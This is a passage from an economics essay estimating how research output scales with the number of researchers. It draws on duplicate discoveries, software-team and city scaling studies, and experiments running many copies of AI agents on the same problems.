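If researchers choose projects at random, an extra researcher is as likely as an existing one to have no rival. The local λ therefore equals the share of distinct discoveries that only one researcher makes. With 100 researchers and 100 projects, for example, about 37 projects attract one researcher and 26 attract more than one, so λ is 37/63, or about 0.6.

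If most discoveries were multiple, as Merton believed, λ would be below 0.5. The modern rates imply a much higher λ. If 3 per cent of research effort goes into duplicates, there are about 0.06 researchers per project and λ is about 0.97, so doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 1.96.

| Type of duplication | Measured or estimated rate | λ in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A rival publishes first, from Hagstrom's survey | about 2.5% of projects | 0.97 |
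| Several papers introduce a term in the same year, from Painter and co-authors | 5.6% of terms | 0.94 |
| A team loses a late race for a protein structure, from Hill and Stein | about 3% of projects | 0.97 |
| A patent completely blocks a later application, from Clancy | at most 8% of patents over a decade | 0.92 |
| Applicants formally contest who invented first | 0.02% of patent applications | above 0.99 |

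For duplication alone to produce a λ of 0.6, 40 per cent of distinct discoveries would have to have been made more than once, and 35 per cent of research effort would have to be wasted on repeats. A λ of 0.2, the average of published regression estimates, would require 65 per cent of effort to be wasted. Gabrovski's growth model implied that 39 per cent of innovations are duplicates, which is also far from any of these counts.

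Real scientists don't choose projects at random, and some proteins attract many more teams than others. In structural biology, 5.6 per cent of the races had three or more competitors, compared with about 2 per cent if teams had chosen at random. The conversion still holds if newcomers favour popular projects as much as existing researchers do, because a newcomer's chance of finding something new still equals the share of existing researchers who have no rival. It fails if newcomers choose differently, for example by all following the latest fashion.

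Important discoveries are more likely to be duplicated, so a simple count may understate the loss. Papers from the protein races received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other papers. But weighting each project by its citations lowers λ by only about 0.01. Clancy uses an illustrative 10 per cent risk of being beaten to an important result. Even if that rate applied to all research, λ would be about 0.90.

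### Abandoned projects and unpublished failures

Many duplicates never reach a database because the losing team gives up. Hill and Stein could observe some teams that had collected their x-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's became public. In the races with suitable records, 1,778 such teams later finished anyway, compared with 979 teams that lost after depositing. If the same ratio holds generally, adding the teams that lost before depositing but later finished would raise the share of losers from about 3 per cent to about 8 per cent and lower λ to about 0.92.

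Not all of that work was wasted, because some of the duplication turned into new research. Teams that lost early spent 1.4 years longer on their projects than teams that lost late. They were also more likely to add other structures to their papers and to write about how the protein worked. Some used the winner's structure to help solve their own.

This count still leaves out teams that gave up altogether. λ would fall to 0.6 only if teams abandoned about 50 full projects' worth of duplicate work for every 100 projects they finished. If they gave up halfway through on average, that would be one abandoned project for every finished one. This is hard to believe, because only 16 per cent of scientists in Hagstrom's survey recalled a rival publishing first more than once. Scientists may forget ideas they dropped after a few weeks, but those took little effort. They may also have dropped projects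 on hearing that a rival was working on them, before anyone published, and the survey would miss those.

Unpublished failures are a different problem. Several teams can spend years on the same dead end without knowing about each other, and Hill and Stein cite work by Akcigit and Liu on the waste this causes. But this waste doesn't necessarily lower λ. Suppose half of the projects in a field are impossible and researchers can't tell which. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number working on possible projects as well as impossible ones. λ then depends on how often researchers on the possible projects make the same discovery, and those duplicates can be counted in the usual way. Publishing failures would still be valuable, because later researchers could avoid repeating them.

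### Partial duplicates and repeated structures

Counting whole papers can also miss a great deal of overlap. Suppose every paper in a field contains ten findings, and each finding has a 35 per cent chance of duplicating somebody else's. In the random-choice model, that much duplication means a λ of about 0.6. But if the overlaps are independent, only about three papers in 100,000 will consist entirely of duplicated findings, so a search for identical papers would find almost none.

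Structural biology is less prone to this error because solving a protein's structure is a well-defined task. Hill and Stein contrast it with economics, where two papers about the effect of the minimum wage may study different places with different methods and reach different results. The second paper adds something, but perhaps much less than the first, and there is no standard way to measure how much less.

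Partial overlap is common among patent applications. In another sample of 1.4 million, examiners rejected 56 per cent at some point for lack of novelty. That figure is far too high to use as a rate of simultaneous duplication because, as Clancy notes, applicants may begin with broad claims that they are prepared to narrow, and the earlier invention may be decades old. When the United States began to publish most applications after 18 months, instead of when it granted the patent, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5 to 15 per cent. Most of the overlap therefore had some cause other than inventors being unable to see what others had recently filed.

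Repeated protein structures are the most serious challenge to the 3 per cent figure. A rushed structure is hard to improve because a better one usually requires new crystals and a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that between 13 and 40 per cent of the structures solved with X-rays are repeats of earlier ones, at a total cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. If all these repeats were simultaneous duplicates, the model would give a λ between 0.86 and 0.54.

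But most of the repeats came after the original had been released. The 40 per cent figure also includes every repeated structure, whether or not it improved on the first. The 13 per cent figure includes only clear improvements, so in those cases the second team added something. Hill and Stein found that improved versions eventually closed about three quarters of the quality gap they attributed to racing.

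The effect on λ depends on whether the share of repeated work rises with the number of researchers. Suppose 13 per cent of effort currently goes into redoing rushed structures. If that share stays the same when the number of researchers doubles, useful output doubles too and λ is 1. If the share rises to 26 per cent, useful output increases by a factor of only 1.70 and λ is 0.77. Hill and Stein's comparison of more and less promising proteins suggests that rivalry makes rushing worse, but it doesn't measure the effect of doubling the whole field's size.

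### Avoiding a race

Scientists can also avoid duplication by choosing projects that nobody else wants. If they always know what their rivals are doing and take the best project still available, nobody repeats anyone else's work. But if the value of the kth-best project is proportional to k^(−0.4), the hundredth is worth about 16 per cent as much as the first, and in a large field total value grows roughly as the number of researchers to the power 0.6. A regression that measured the value of discoveries would give a λ of about 0.6, while a count of duplicates would imply a λ of 1.

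This could reconcile the low regression estimates with the rarity of visible duplicates. Scientists plausibly behave this way to some extent, since the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey greatly overestimated the risk of losing a race. A scientist who expects a 27 per cent risk may give up a valuable project that they would have pursued at 3 per cent.

The First World War provides a partial test of whether scientists avoid duplication mainly by keeping track of their rivals, because it suddenly made it much harder for scientists on opposite sides to follow one another's work. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent. Clancy reports that the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike each year. If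 scientists had relied mainly on tracking their rivals, the titles should have become more alike as they repeated each other's research more often.

The comparison is rough, because similar titles don't always mean similar results and the war changed what scientists worked on. But it suggests that there were enough possible projects for the two groups' work to diverge without coordination. Those projects may have varied greatly in value, so newcomers could still have added less than the scientists already at work, even if they rarely repeated anyone's work.

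## Scaling studies of teams, cities and scientific fields

Researchers also look for λ by comparing groups of different sizes, such as teams or cities. They plot each group's output against its number of people on logarithmic scales and read the exponent from the slope. An exponent above 1 means larger groups produce more per person. Some plot output per person instead, which lowers the slope by 1, so an exponent of −0.2 for output per person is the same as 0.8 for total output.

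Several of these studies report exponents well above 1, but this doesn't establish that complementarity outweighs duplication. A scaling exponent describes how large groups differ from small ones, while λ describes how a whole field's progress would change if it had more researchers, and the two values can differ widely.

### Software teams

Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of an IBM operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the code, experienced programmers have to teach them, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with.

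Suppose ten programmers take on five newcomers. At first, each newcomer does a quarter of a normal workload and takes up half of an experienced colleague's time. Output falls from 10 units to 8.75, which gives an exponent of about −0.33. Once the newcomers know the code, output could rise to 15, and the exponent would be 1. Brooks's observation is therefore compatible with a high λ over a longer period.

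Open-source projects provide much more data, because their public records show who changed what and when. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, studied 164 such projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of active developers with the number of commits (sets of changes submitted to the shared code). The average exponent was about 4/3, so a window with twice as many developers had about 2.5 times as many commits. For the Apache web server, the exponent was 1.5.

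The software changes little between windows a few days or weeks apart, so β has little influence on the comparison. But the windows may differ in other ways. Suppose ten developers make two commits each in a quiet week, and twenty make three each in the week before a release. Output triples when the number of developers doubles, so the exponent is 1.58. The deadline brought in more developers and made each of them busier, which would produce this exponent even if no developer made another more productive.

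Sornette and his co-authors proposed two explanations. One is that commits trigger further commits, for example when a developer notices a bug in somebody else's change and fixes it. This is a real interaction, but it also shows why commits are a poor measure of progress. A feature produces two commits if it needs a repair and only one if it works the first time.

Their other explanation is that a larger group is more likely to include an exceptionally prolific developer, which would raise output even without cooperation. In most projects a few people do most of the work, so commits per developer have a Pareto tail. If the tail exponent, μ, is below 1, the most prolific person accounts for a large share of the total, and the typical output of c developers grows as c^(1/μ). With a μ of 0.75, doubling the group multiplies typical output by 2.5. If the most prolific person moved from a small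 project to a large one, the measured exponent would rise even if nobody wrote any more software. But for Apache, the estimated μ of 0.92 implies an exponent of only 1.09, so this can't explain all of the measured 1.5.

Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer reported the opposite result in 2016. They studied 58 large projects and measured output by how much text developers changed in a week and by commits. They counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member, because a developer who stays away for longer has about a 10 per cent chance of returning.

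*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016), a reply to Scholtes and his co-authors, summarises their results. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who found that people contribute less individually as their group grows. Output per team member fell with team size to the power −0.75 for commits and −0.86 for changed text. Total output therefore rose with team size to the power 0.25 for commits and 0.14 for changed text, so doubling the team added only 19 and 10 per cent respectively. When Scholtes and his co-authors divided output by the number of developers active that week, the decline was much milder, with exponents of −0.24 and −0.36.

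People who contribute once and never return may explain much of this difference. Suppose a project has 20 regular developers, who together make 100 commits a week, and 80 people who each made a single commit during the past 295 days. If the number of one-time contributors rises to 320, the team grows from 100 people to 340, but output rises only from about 102 commits a week to about 108. The exponent is 0.04, even though nobody has duplicated or obstructed anyone's work.

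Maillart and Sornette attributed the disagreement partly to the choice of projects. Most projects in the 2014 study were small, and its exponent fell to around 1 or below when more than 30 to 50 developers were active. They also argued that averages are misleading when a few people do most of the work.

Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested the first explanation by applying each team's method to the other team's projects. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of projects. They also found a bias in each method. They could reproduce the 2014 averages only by leaving out every 250-day period in which the relationship between developers and output was not statistically strong, which removes many of the periods with low exponents. Including those periods lowered the average exponent by about 15 per cent.

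The bias in the 2016 method probably comes from code that developers wrote before they made a project public. When a team of one or two people uploads months of earlier work, it appears enormously productive. Gut and Goldman removed the first 330 days of each project to reduce this effect. The table shows how many projects had more than proportional output before and after each correction.

| Method | Projects from the 2014 study: original | Projects from the 2014 study: corrected | Projects from the 2016 study: original | Projects from the 2016 study: corrected |
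|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | 147 of 148 | 134 of 148 | 55 of 58 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | 29 of 159 | 65 of 150 | 0 of 58 | 11 of 57 |

Even after these corrections, one method finds more than proportional output in about 85 per cent of all projects and the other in about 37 per cent. The remaining difference may come from how the two methods define a team, a question Gut and Goldman left for later work.

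Gote and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, grouped a larger collection of projects by team size. As Gut and Goldman report, they found that output increased slightly more than proportionally with team size in teams of fewer than 20 people and less than proportionally in larger ones. Productivity was also lower where developers put more of their effort into editing other people's code. Scholtes and his co-authors had linked developers who edited one another's work, and *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) uses the density of these links as a proxy for coordination costs. The proxy is imperfect because programmers also edit a colleague's code to build on it.

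### Why a team's exponent differs from a field's

Even if the pattern for small and large teams is right, we can infer little from it about λ for a whole field, because a field can grow by adding teams instead of enlarging existing ones. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Team size | Ideas per year | Ideas per person | Exponent since previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | — |
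| 4 | 8 | 2 | 1.42 |
| 8 | 14 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 20 | 1.25 | 0.51 |

A field with 400 researchers does best with 100 teams of four, which produce 800 ideas. With 800 researchers, it can have 200 such teams and produce 1,600 ideas. If the teams never duplicate one another's work, λ is 1, even though the exponents for individual teams range from 0.51 to 1.42. Duplication between teams would bring λ below 1 without changing any of the exponents in the table.

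Real teams also work on problems of different difficulty. A laboratory may assign two people to an easy problem and ten to a hard one. If each problem leads to one paper, the larger team will look one-fifth as productive per person, even though the two people might never have solved the hard problem. Conversely, if the best laboratories attract the most staff, large teams will look productive partly because their members were already better researchers.

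### Scientists and their co-authors

Studies of scientists' careers usually measure output by papers. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (Petersen, Riccaboni and colleagues, 2012) examined 300 physicists: the 100 most cited, 100 others who were highly cited, and 100 assistant professors. The number of papers a physicist published in a year scaled with the number of different co-authors that year, with exponents of 0.68, 0.52 and 0.51 for the three groups respectively. Doubling the number of co-authors was therefore associated with about 60 per cent more papers in the first group and a little over 40 per cent more in the others.

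Petersen and his co-authors suggest that papers rise less than proportionally with the number of co-authors because of the costs of managing, coordinating and training people, and that the top physicists may be better managers. But the number of co-authors also depends on the number of papers. If a physicist writes every paper with three new people, papers and co-authors rise in exact proportion and the exponent is 1, even if the co-authors contribute nothing. A single paper with 50 authors can lower the exponent, because it adds one paper and 49 co-authors to the year's count.

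The results also depend on what is being compared. When Petersen and his co-authors compared physicists with one another, using each one's average yearly output and typical number of co-authors, the exponent was 0.74 for the most cited group and 0.25 for the other highly cited group.

Shared credit can also make collaboration look more productive than it is. Suppose four scientists each write two papers a year alone, then form a team that writes six a year, and all four sign every paper. Each now publishes three times as many papers, but their combined output has fallen from eight a year to six. A study of individual careers would show a large benefit from collaboration, even though the field produced fewer papers.

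Even if a team writes fewer papers than its members would write alone, its papers could be worth more in total. In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. Teams typically produced more highly cited work than individuals, and their advantage grew over time. In science and engineering, the average team paper received 1.7 times as many citations as the average solo paper in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000.

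The higher citation counts of team papers don't establish that teams produce more per researcher. If a paper by four people receives 2.1 times as many citations as a solo paper, it receives only about half as many per author. Whether the team was worthwhile depends on how much time the four people spent on the paper, which the data do not record. Authors also cite their own earlier papers and tell colleagues about them, so a paper with more authors would attract more citations even if it were no better.

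Large and small teams may also produce different kinds of work. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They scored each work by whether later authors who cited it also cited the earlier work it drew on. Suppose 100 later papers cite a new paper, its sources or both, with 60 citing only the new paper, 20 citing both and 20 citing only the sources. Subtracting the 20 that cite both from the 60 that cite only the new paper, then dividing by 100, gives a score of 0.4. A high score suggests that the new paper replaced its sources, and a negative score suggests that it mainly extended them.

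Disruption scores fell as teams grew, even when Wu and his co-authors compared the same people in teams of different sizes. An economist who measures output by citations may therefore favor larger teams, while one who wants new directions may prefer more small ones. Both kinds of work raise A in the idea production function, but neither citations nor disruption scores measure by how much.

### Cities

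*Invention in the city* (Bettencourt, Lobo and Strumsky, 2007) compared patenting in 331 American metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2001. Patents scaled with population to the power 1.29 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.26 to 1.32). A city with ten times as many people therefore produced more than 19 times as many patents, or nearly twice as many per resident.

Patents could rise faster than population because inventors in large cities are more productive, or because large cities have more inventors per resident. The second explanation fits the data much better. The number of inventors rose with population to the power 1.24, while patents rose with the number of inventors to the power 0.98, so patents per inventor were almost the same in cities of every size. The exponent of 1.29 relating patents to population therefore mainly reflects where inventors live, and is not evidence that λ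 is above 1.

Bettencourt and his co-authors also tested whether contact between inventors explained the result. They counted the links between people who had shared a patent, and found that a city's patents rose less than proportionally with the number of links, with an exponent of 0.82.

The exponent of 0.98 looks more like an estimate of λ, because it relates patents to inventors instead of residents. It could still overstate λ, since Bettencourt and his co-authors counted only people who had received a patent. Suppose a small city has 100 researchers, 80 of whom obtain one patent each, and a larger city has 200, of whom only 120 do, because more of them lose races to rivals. Patents rise in proportion to inventors, so the exponent is 1, but it is only 0.58 when all researchers are counted.

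Changes over time in the same data imply a different exponent, about 0.77. Between 1980 and 2000, the average number of inventors per city rose from 633 to 2,069 and the average number of patents from 690 to 1,724. Much of the difference could come from shared credit, since the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.6 to 2.5. Ideas may also have become harder to find, which would be an effect of β.

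Nomaler, Frenken and Heimeriks (2014), in *On scaling of scientific knowledge production in U.S. metropolitan areas*, found that scientific publications per resident also rise with city size. They found much more variation among cities of 100,000 to 500,000 people than among larger ones, which they attribute to the critical mass that a scientific centre needs. Because they measured papers per resident, not per scientist, their result could again reflect where scientists live.

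### Inventors who move to larger clusters

Following the same inventors over time makes it easier to separate the effect of a place from the ability of its people. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, used data on 109,846 American inventors and found that they produced more patents after moving to a larger cluster, which he defined as all the inventors in one field in one city. The elasticity was 0.0676, so doubling a cluster's size raised each inventor's patents by about 4.8 per cent. This corresponds to the cluster's total patents growing with its size to the power of 1.07.

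Moretti also studied Rochester, New York, where Kodak employed more than half of all inventors in 1996. As digital photography replaced film, Kodak cut its inventors by 84 per cent, and the city's cluster shrank by 49 per cent relative to other cities. According to the working-paper version of Moretti's study, the productivity of inventors outside Kodak and photography fell by about 21 per cent relative to similar inventors elsewhere. That implies an elasticity of at least 0.3, more than four times the main estimate. But the collapse of the city's largest high-tech employer may have hurt other firms in many ways besides leaving their inventors with fewer peers.

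In July 2026 the *American Economic Review* published a comment by Michael Wiebe (2026) criticizing Moretti's paper, which had appeared in the same journal. Moretti had used inventors' moves to check whether inventors who were already becoming more productive were choosing larger clusters. Wiebe points out that the test did not use the change in cluster size that each move caused. When he corrected this, he found no effect, although errors in the data about who had moved could have hidden one.

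Moretti's other check used an instrumental variable based on firms' growth in other cities. A programming error left the data unsorted by city, so some of the changes he calculated were differences between cities instead of changes within a city over time. After Wiebe fixed the error, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

Wiebe also reversed a result about the quality of patents. Moretti had added 0.00001 to each citation count before taking its logarithm, to include uncited patents. This gives an uncited patent a value of −11.5, so the difference between no citations and one is larger than almost any difference between cited patents. Using a method that avoids this problem, Wiebe finds in an appendix that citations per patent fall as clusters grow. He suggests that firms in large clusters may file more low-quality patents to use in lawsuits.

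Correcting another error strengthens the case for clusters. Wiebe explains in a blog post, *Moretti replication published in AER*, that the error had hidden a much stronger relationship between cluster size and patenting in the largest clusters. The correlation also survives, with an elasticity of 0.0588 in his version of the data, but there is no good evidence that larger clusters cause inventors to produce more.

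Even a causal elasticity of 0.07 would not imply a λ of 1.07. Moretti compared inventors in the same field and year, which removes anything that affects the field equally everywhere, including duplication between cities. If the number of computer scientists doubled in every American city, each might produce 4.8 per cent more from having more local colleagues but 20 per cent less because more people across the country were working on the same problems. Total output would rise by a factor of about 1.68, which gives a λ of 0.75, but Moretti's method would still give an exponent of 1.07.

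### Growing scientific fields

A whole scientific field is closer to what λ describes, since it includes duplication between teams and cities. Luís Bettencourt, David Kaiser and co-authors studied six fields in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (2008), including quantum computing, carbon nanotubes and research on prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases. They compared the number of new papers with the number of new authors as each field grew. The exponent was above 1 in some fields and below 1 in others.

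These exponents combine λ with the effect of accumulated knowledge. Suppose papers measured ideas perfectly and a field's stock of results, A, doubled whenever its number of authors, L, did. The number of new ideas per year is proportional to L^λ A^(1 − β), so the measured exponent would be λ + 1 − β. With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5, it would be 1.2. The field would appear to have strong complementarity even though researchers were duplicating a good deal of one another's work, because fields with more authors would also have more earlier results to build on.

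A field may also publish more papers without progressing faster. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers in a year, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already well known. New papers became less likely to join the most cited ones, and the list of most cited papers changed more slowly. Chu and Evans argue that researchers who face too many new papers fall back on familiar ones, which makes it hard for good new ideas to gain attention across the field.

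This would be a stepping-on-toes effect without any duplication. If each of 1,000 researchers writes two papers a year and reads 200, every paper gets 100 readers on average, and each researcher sees a tenth of the field's new work. If the number of researchers doubles, papers still get 100 readers each, but each researcher sees only a twentieth of the new work. A result that matters only to specialists loses little, but one that challenges an assumption shared by the whole field has to persuade twice as many people, starting with the same number of readers.

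Citations can't show how much this slows progress. A paper's chance of being among the 50 most cited must fall as the field grows, even if researchers consider every new idea fairly. That doesn't explain why the list changes more slowly, but the field's age might. Fields tend to be largest when they are oldest, and a mature field may have fewer fundamental results left to find. If so, some of the slowdown that Chu and Evans attribute to the number of papers is an effect of β.

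## Experiments with AI systems working in parallel

Large human teams, cities and fields differ from small ones in many ways besides size. AI systems allow a cleaner comparison, because an experimenter can give one problem to 1, 10 or 100 copies of the same system for the same length of time, and repeat the trial as often as the budget allows. The copies are equally able, so talent dilution can't affect the result, and every group starts from the same stock of ideas. Few such experiments have used real research problems, but several come close enough to give a rough value of λ.

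### Many attempts at the same problem

The simplest experiment is repeated sampling, in which a language model attempts the same problem many times without drawing on its other attempts. Researchers report the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, which they call coverage or pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for parallel attempts at an uncertain goal.

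Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage on five sets of problems. One set, SWE-bench Lite, consists of real software faults reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of these with one attempt each, 29.6 per cent with five and 56 per cent with 250. If p had been 0.159 for every problem, five attempts would have solved 58 per cent and 250 would have solved practically all.

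Coverage falls short because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 20 problems out of 100 and never on the other 80. Its average success rate is 16 per cent, but a second attempt raises coverage only to 19.2 per cent, and more attempts can never raise it above 20 per cent. λ for the first doubling is 0.26, whereas it would be 0.88 if every problem had a 16 per cent chance of success. Attempts by copies of one model are correlated in the sense that when one copy fails, the others are likely to fail on the same problem.

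In the table, research output is the share of problems solved, and λ is the average over each range. The model and the problems stay the same, while computing grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

| Problems and model | Attempts per problem | Share solved | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 1 to 5 | 15.9% to 29.6% | 0.39 |
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 to 250 | 29.6% to 56% | 0.16 |
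| Programming contests, Gemma-2B | 1 to 10,000 | 0.02% to 7.1% | 0.64 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 to 10,000 | 82.9% to 98.4% | 0.04 |

λ is highest where a single attempt almost never works, as the theory of parallel attempts predicts. Brown and colleagues found that coverage c often follows the curve log c = a k^b, with a and b both negative. Differentiating gives a local λ of b log c, which shrinks towards zero as coverage approaches 100 per cent. A curve through the first and last SWE-bench Lite results has a b of about −0.21, so λ falls from 0.38 at the first attempt to 0.12 at the 250th.

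Using coverage to measure output also assumes that somebody can recognise a correct solution. Programmers can run tests on code, but a mathematical answer may have no automatic check. Brown and colleagues chose among the mathematics answers by majority vote or with a model trained to score them. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts then raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent at best, a λ of about 0.005. The extra attempts produced more correct answers, but the selection methods failed to pick them out.

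Making parallel attempts differ could reduce correlated failures. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested this in a mathematics competition, using eight parallel attempts by an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. The baseline averaged 39.3 over 21 runs. Three mixtures of problem-solving strategies scored 40, 40 and 38, and none of the 23 changes tested reliably improved on the baseline. The best variant scored 41, then 38 and 34 in two repeat runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. With a smaller model, 32 attempts scored 26 and eight attempts scored 31, so there is no sign that quadrupling the attempts helped.

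These values of λ apply to a field in which everyone works on the same problems. A research manager with 250 unsolved problems and enough resources for 250 attempts could instead try each problem once. At a success rate of 15.9 per cent, that would solve about 40 problems, whereas 250 attempts at a single problem can solve only one. Under this arrangement, λ is 1 as long as there are plenty of untried problems.

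### Copies that have the same ideas

Spreading out is harder when the workers must also come up with the problems. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model generate thousands of research ideas and found that most were duplicates. Suppose a model can produce 200 ideas on a topic, all equally likely. After 400 requests it would have produced about 173 different ideas, and after 800 about 196, so λ for that doubling is 0.18. If some ideas are much more likely than others, the repeats start sooner.

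Reviewers who did not know the source of each idea rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel than those of human experts. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) describes a later experiment in which 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas. Once reviewers could see the results, the scores of the AI-generated ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. So even a count of distinct ideas can overstate how much research a large group of copies would do.

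Using several different models may help less than hoped. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models gave similar answers to open-ended questions, as did a single model when asked repeatedly. Agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor) show a similar tendency when they do research. *Athanor* (2026) reports that a team of agents working on how to train language models converged on the same training data.

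Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares copies of one model to a hundred Einsteins, who might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr. He regards the sameness of the copies as a severe limitation today but expects it to ease, because developers can modify AI systems much more freely than anyone can modify people. If he is right, λ for AI research could rise as developers learn to make the copies differ.

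### Groups of agents

When agents improve a single piece of work over many hours, the order in which they find things matters, and the result depends on β as well as λ. Larger groups get further, so they spend more of their time on harder problems. An experimenter can remove this effect by comparing how long each group takes to reach the same result. In the idea production function, the time needed to raise technology from one given level to another is proportional to L^(−λ), whatever β is. If N agents take time T(N), then:

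λ = log(T(1)/T(N)) / log N

The best data for this calculation come from *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta and two universities. Their system worked on 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, using 1, 2, 4 or 8 agents for up to 72 hours. Each agent had its own graphics processor (GPU), and all used a shared database of earlier solutions. The researchers scored the system by the percentage of human entrants it would have beaten.

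They fitted a curve to the scores for different numbers of agents and hours. The table shows how long, according to that curve, each group would take to match what one agent achieves in 24 hours.

| Agents | Hours needed | Total agent-hours | λ since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | — |
| 2 | 8.1 | 16 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 16 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 19 | 0.72 |

The raw scores agree fairly well. Four agents scored 56.9 after three hours, and one agent scored 56.8 after 24. But each score has a standard error of more than three points, and for a single agent three points correspond to about a 50 per cent difference in time. The fall in λ from row to row is also partly due to the formula the researchers chose for their curve. The evidence for a λ above 1 at the start is therefore suggestive at best.

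Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the larger groups' advantage to the variety of their solutions. A single agent tends to get stuck refining its early approach, whereas several agents build up a range of solutions to develop and combine. This advantage depended on sharing solutions. When eight agents started every solution from scratch without seeing earlier ones, they scored 64.0 after 24 hours and 65.2 after 72, barely ahead of the single agent's 63.5. Even with sharing, eight agents did no better than four after 72 hours. Because every new agent brought another GPU, these values of λ reflect increases in both researchers and equipment. They would probably be lower if the agents had to share a fixed number of processors.

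*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies the largest groups of agents. Up to 1,024 identical agents spent six hours rebuilding a well-known program without seeing its source code, choosing their own tasks and announcing them to one another. This is engineering, where the goal is clear and the work divides more easily than in most research. Across five programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3 per cent with one agent to 20.7 with eight, 26.5 with 32 and 28.8 with 128. On the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9 per cent with one agent to 50.9 with 128 and 55.1 with 1,024.

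These final scores would give an exponent of only 0.08 between one agent and 128, but that isn't λ, because the larger groups had already passed the easier tests. The time taken to reach a given score is more useful. On pandoc, groups of 8, 32 and 128 agents had passed 30 per cent of the tests by the checks at 90, 60 and 30 minutes respectively. If these were the exact times, λ would be 0.29 from 8 agents to 32 and 0.5 from 32 to 128. But if the checks were half an hour apart, the 8 agents took between 60 and 90 minutes and the 128 took at most 30, which shows only that λ between 8 and 128 agents was above 0.25.

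### Dividing a fixed budget

Some experimenters divide a fixed budget among more agents. This lets them determine whether λ is above or below 1, but not calculate its value. If λ is 1, four agents with a quarter of the budget each will get as far as one agent with all of it. They will get further if λ is above 1 and less far if it is below 1.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, matching the total number of steps. On questions about company finances, a group with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent, because its members could look into different sources at once. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, independent agents scored 70 per cent lower than a single agent. Making an item there takes a few steps in a fixed order. A group would assign one agent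 to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do both at once. None of the six sets of tasks was original research, but the range of results makes it unlikely that one value of λ could describe everything AI researchers do.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to research. One agent, or four working separately, received the same total budget. On average, four agents did better than one by 21 per cent in a programming contest, 14 per cent in speeding up code for a simulated processor and 10 per cent on another optimisation problem. In the fourth task, improving the training of a small language model, they did no better than one. With a fixed budget, a λ of 1 would produce a tie, so this result is not evidence of duplication.

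However, the single agent was a weak baseline. As its record of past attempts grew, it made smaller and smaller changes, and in the processor task two thirds of its spending went on turns that produced no new solution. Four agents with shorter histories had less time to get stuck. Tan and her co-authors tested this by giving agents that had stopped improving in the programming contest 30 more proposals each. Some kept their histories, and others started afresh from the best solution so far. In this test, total effort does increase with the number of agents, so λ can be calculated from the gains.

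| Agents | Gain if they keep their histories | λ relative to one agent | Gain if they start afresh | λ relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | — | 4.5% | — |
| 4, working separately | 1.9% | 0.12 | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| 4, sharing solutions | 1.4% | −0.10 | 9.2% | 0.52 |

Each figure is the average of only three runs, and the gains varied widely. The groups of four also started from better solutions, which were probably harder to improve, so the true λ may be higher. The same four agents gained several times as much after a change in what they remembered, so any λ measured with AI agents is specific to how they were organised.

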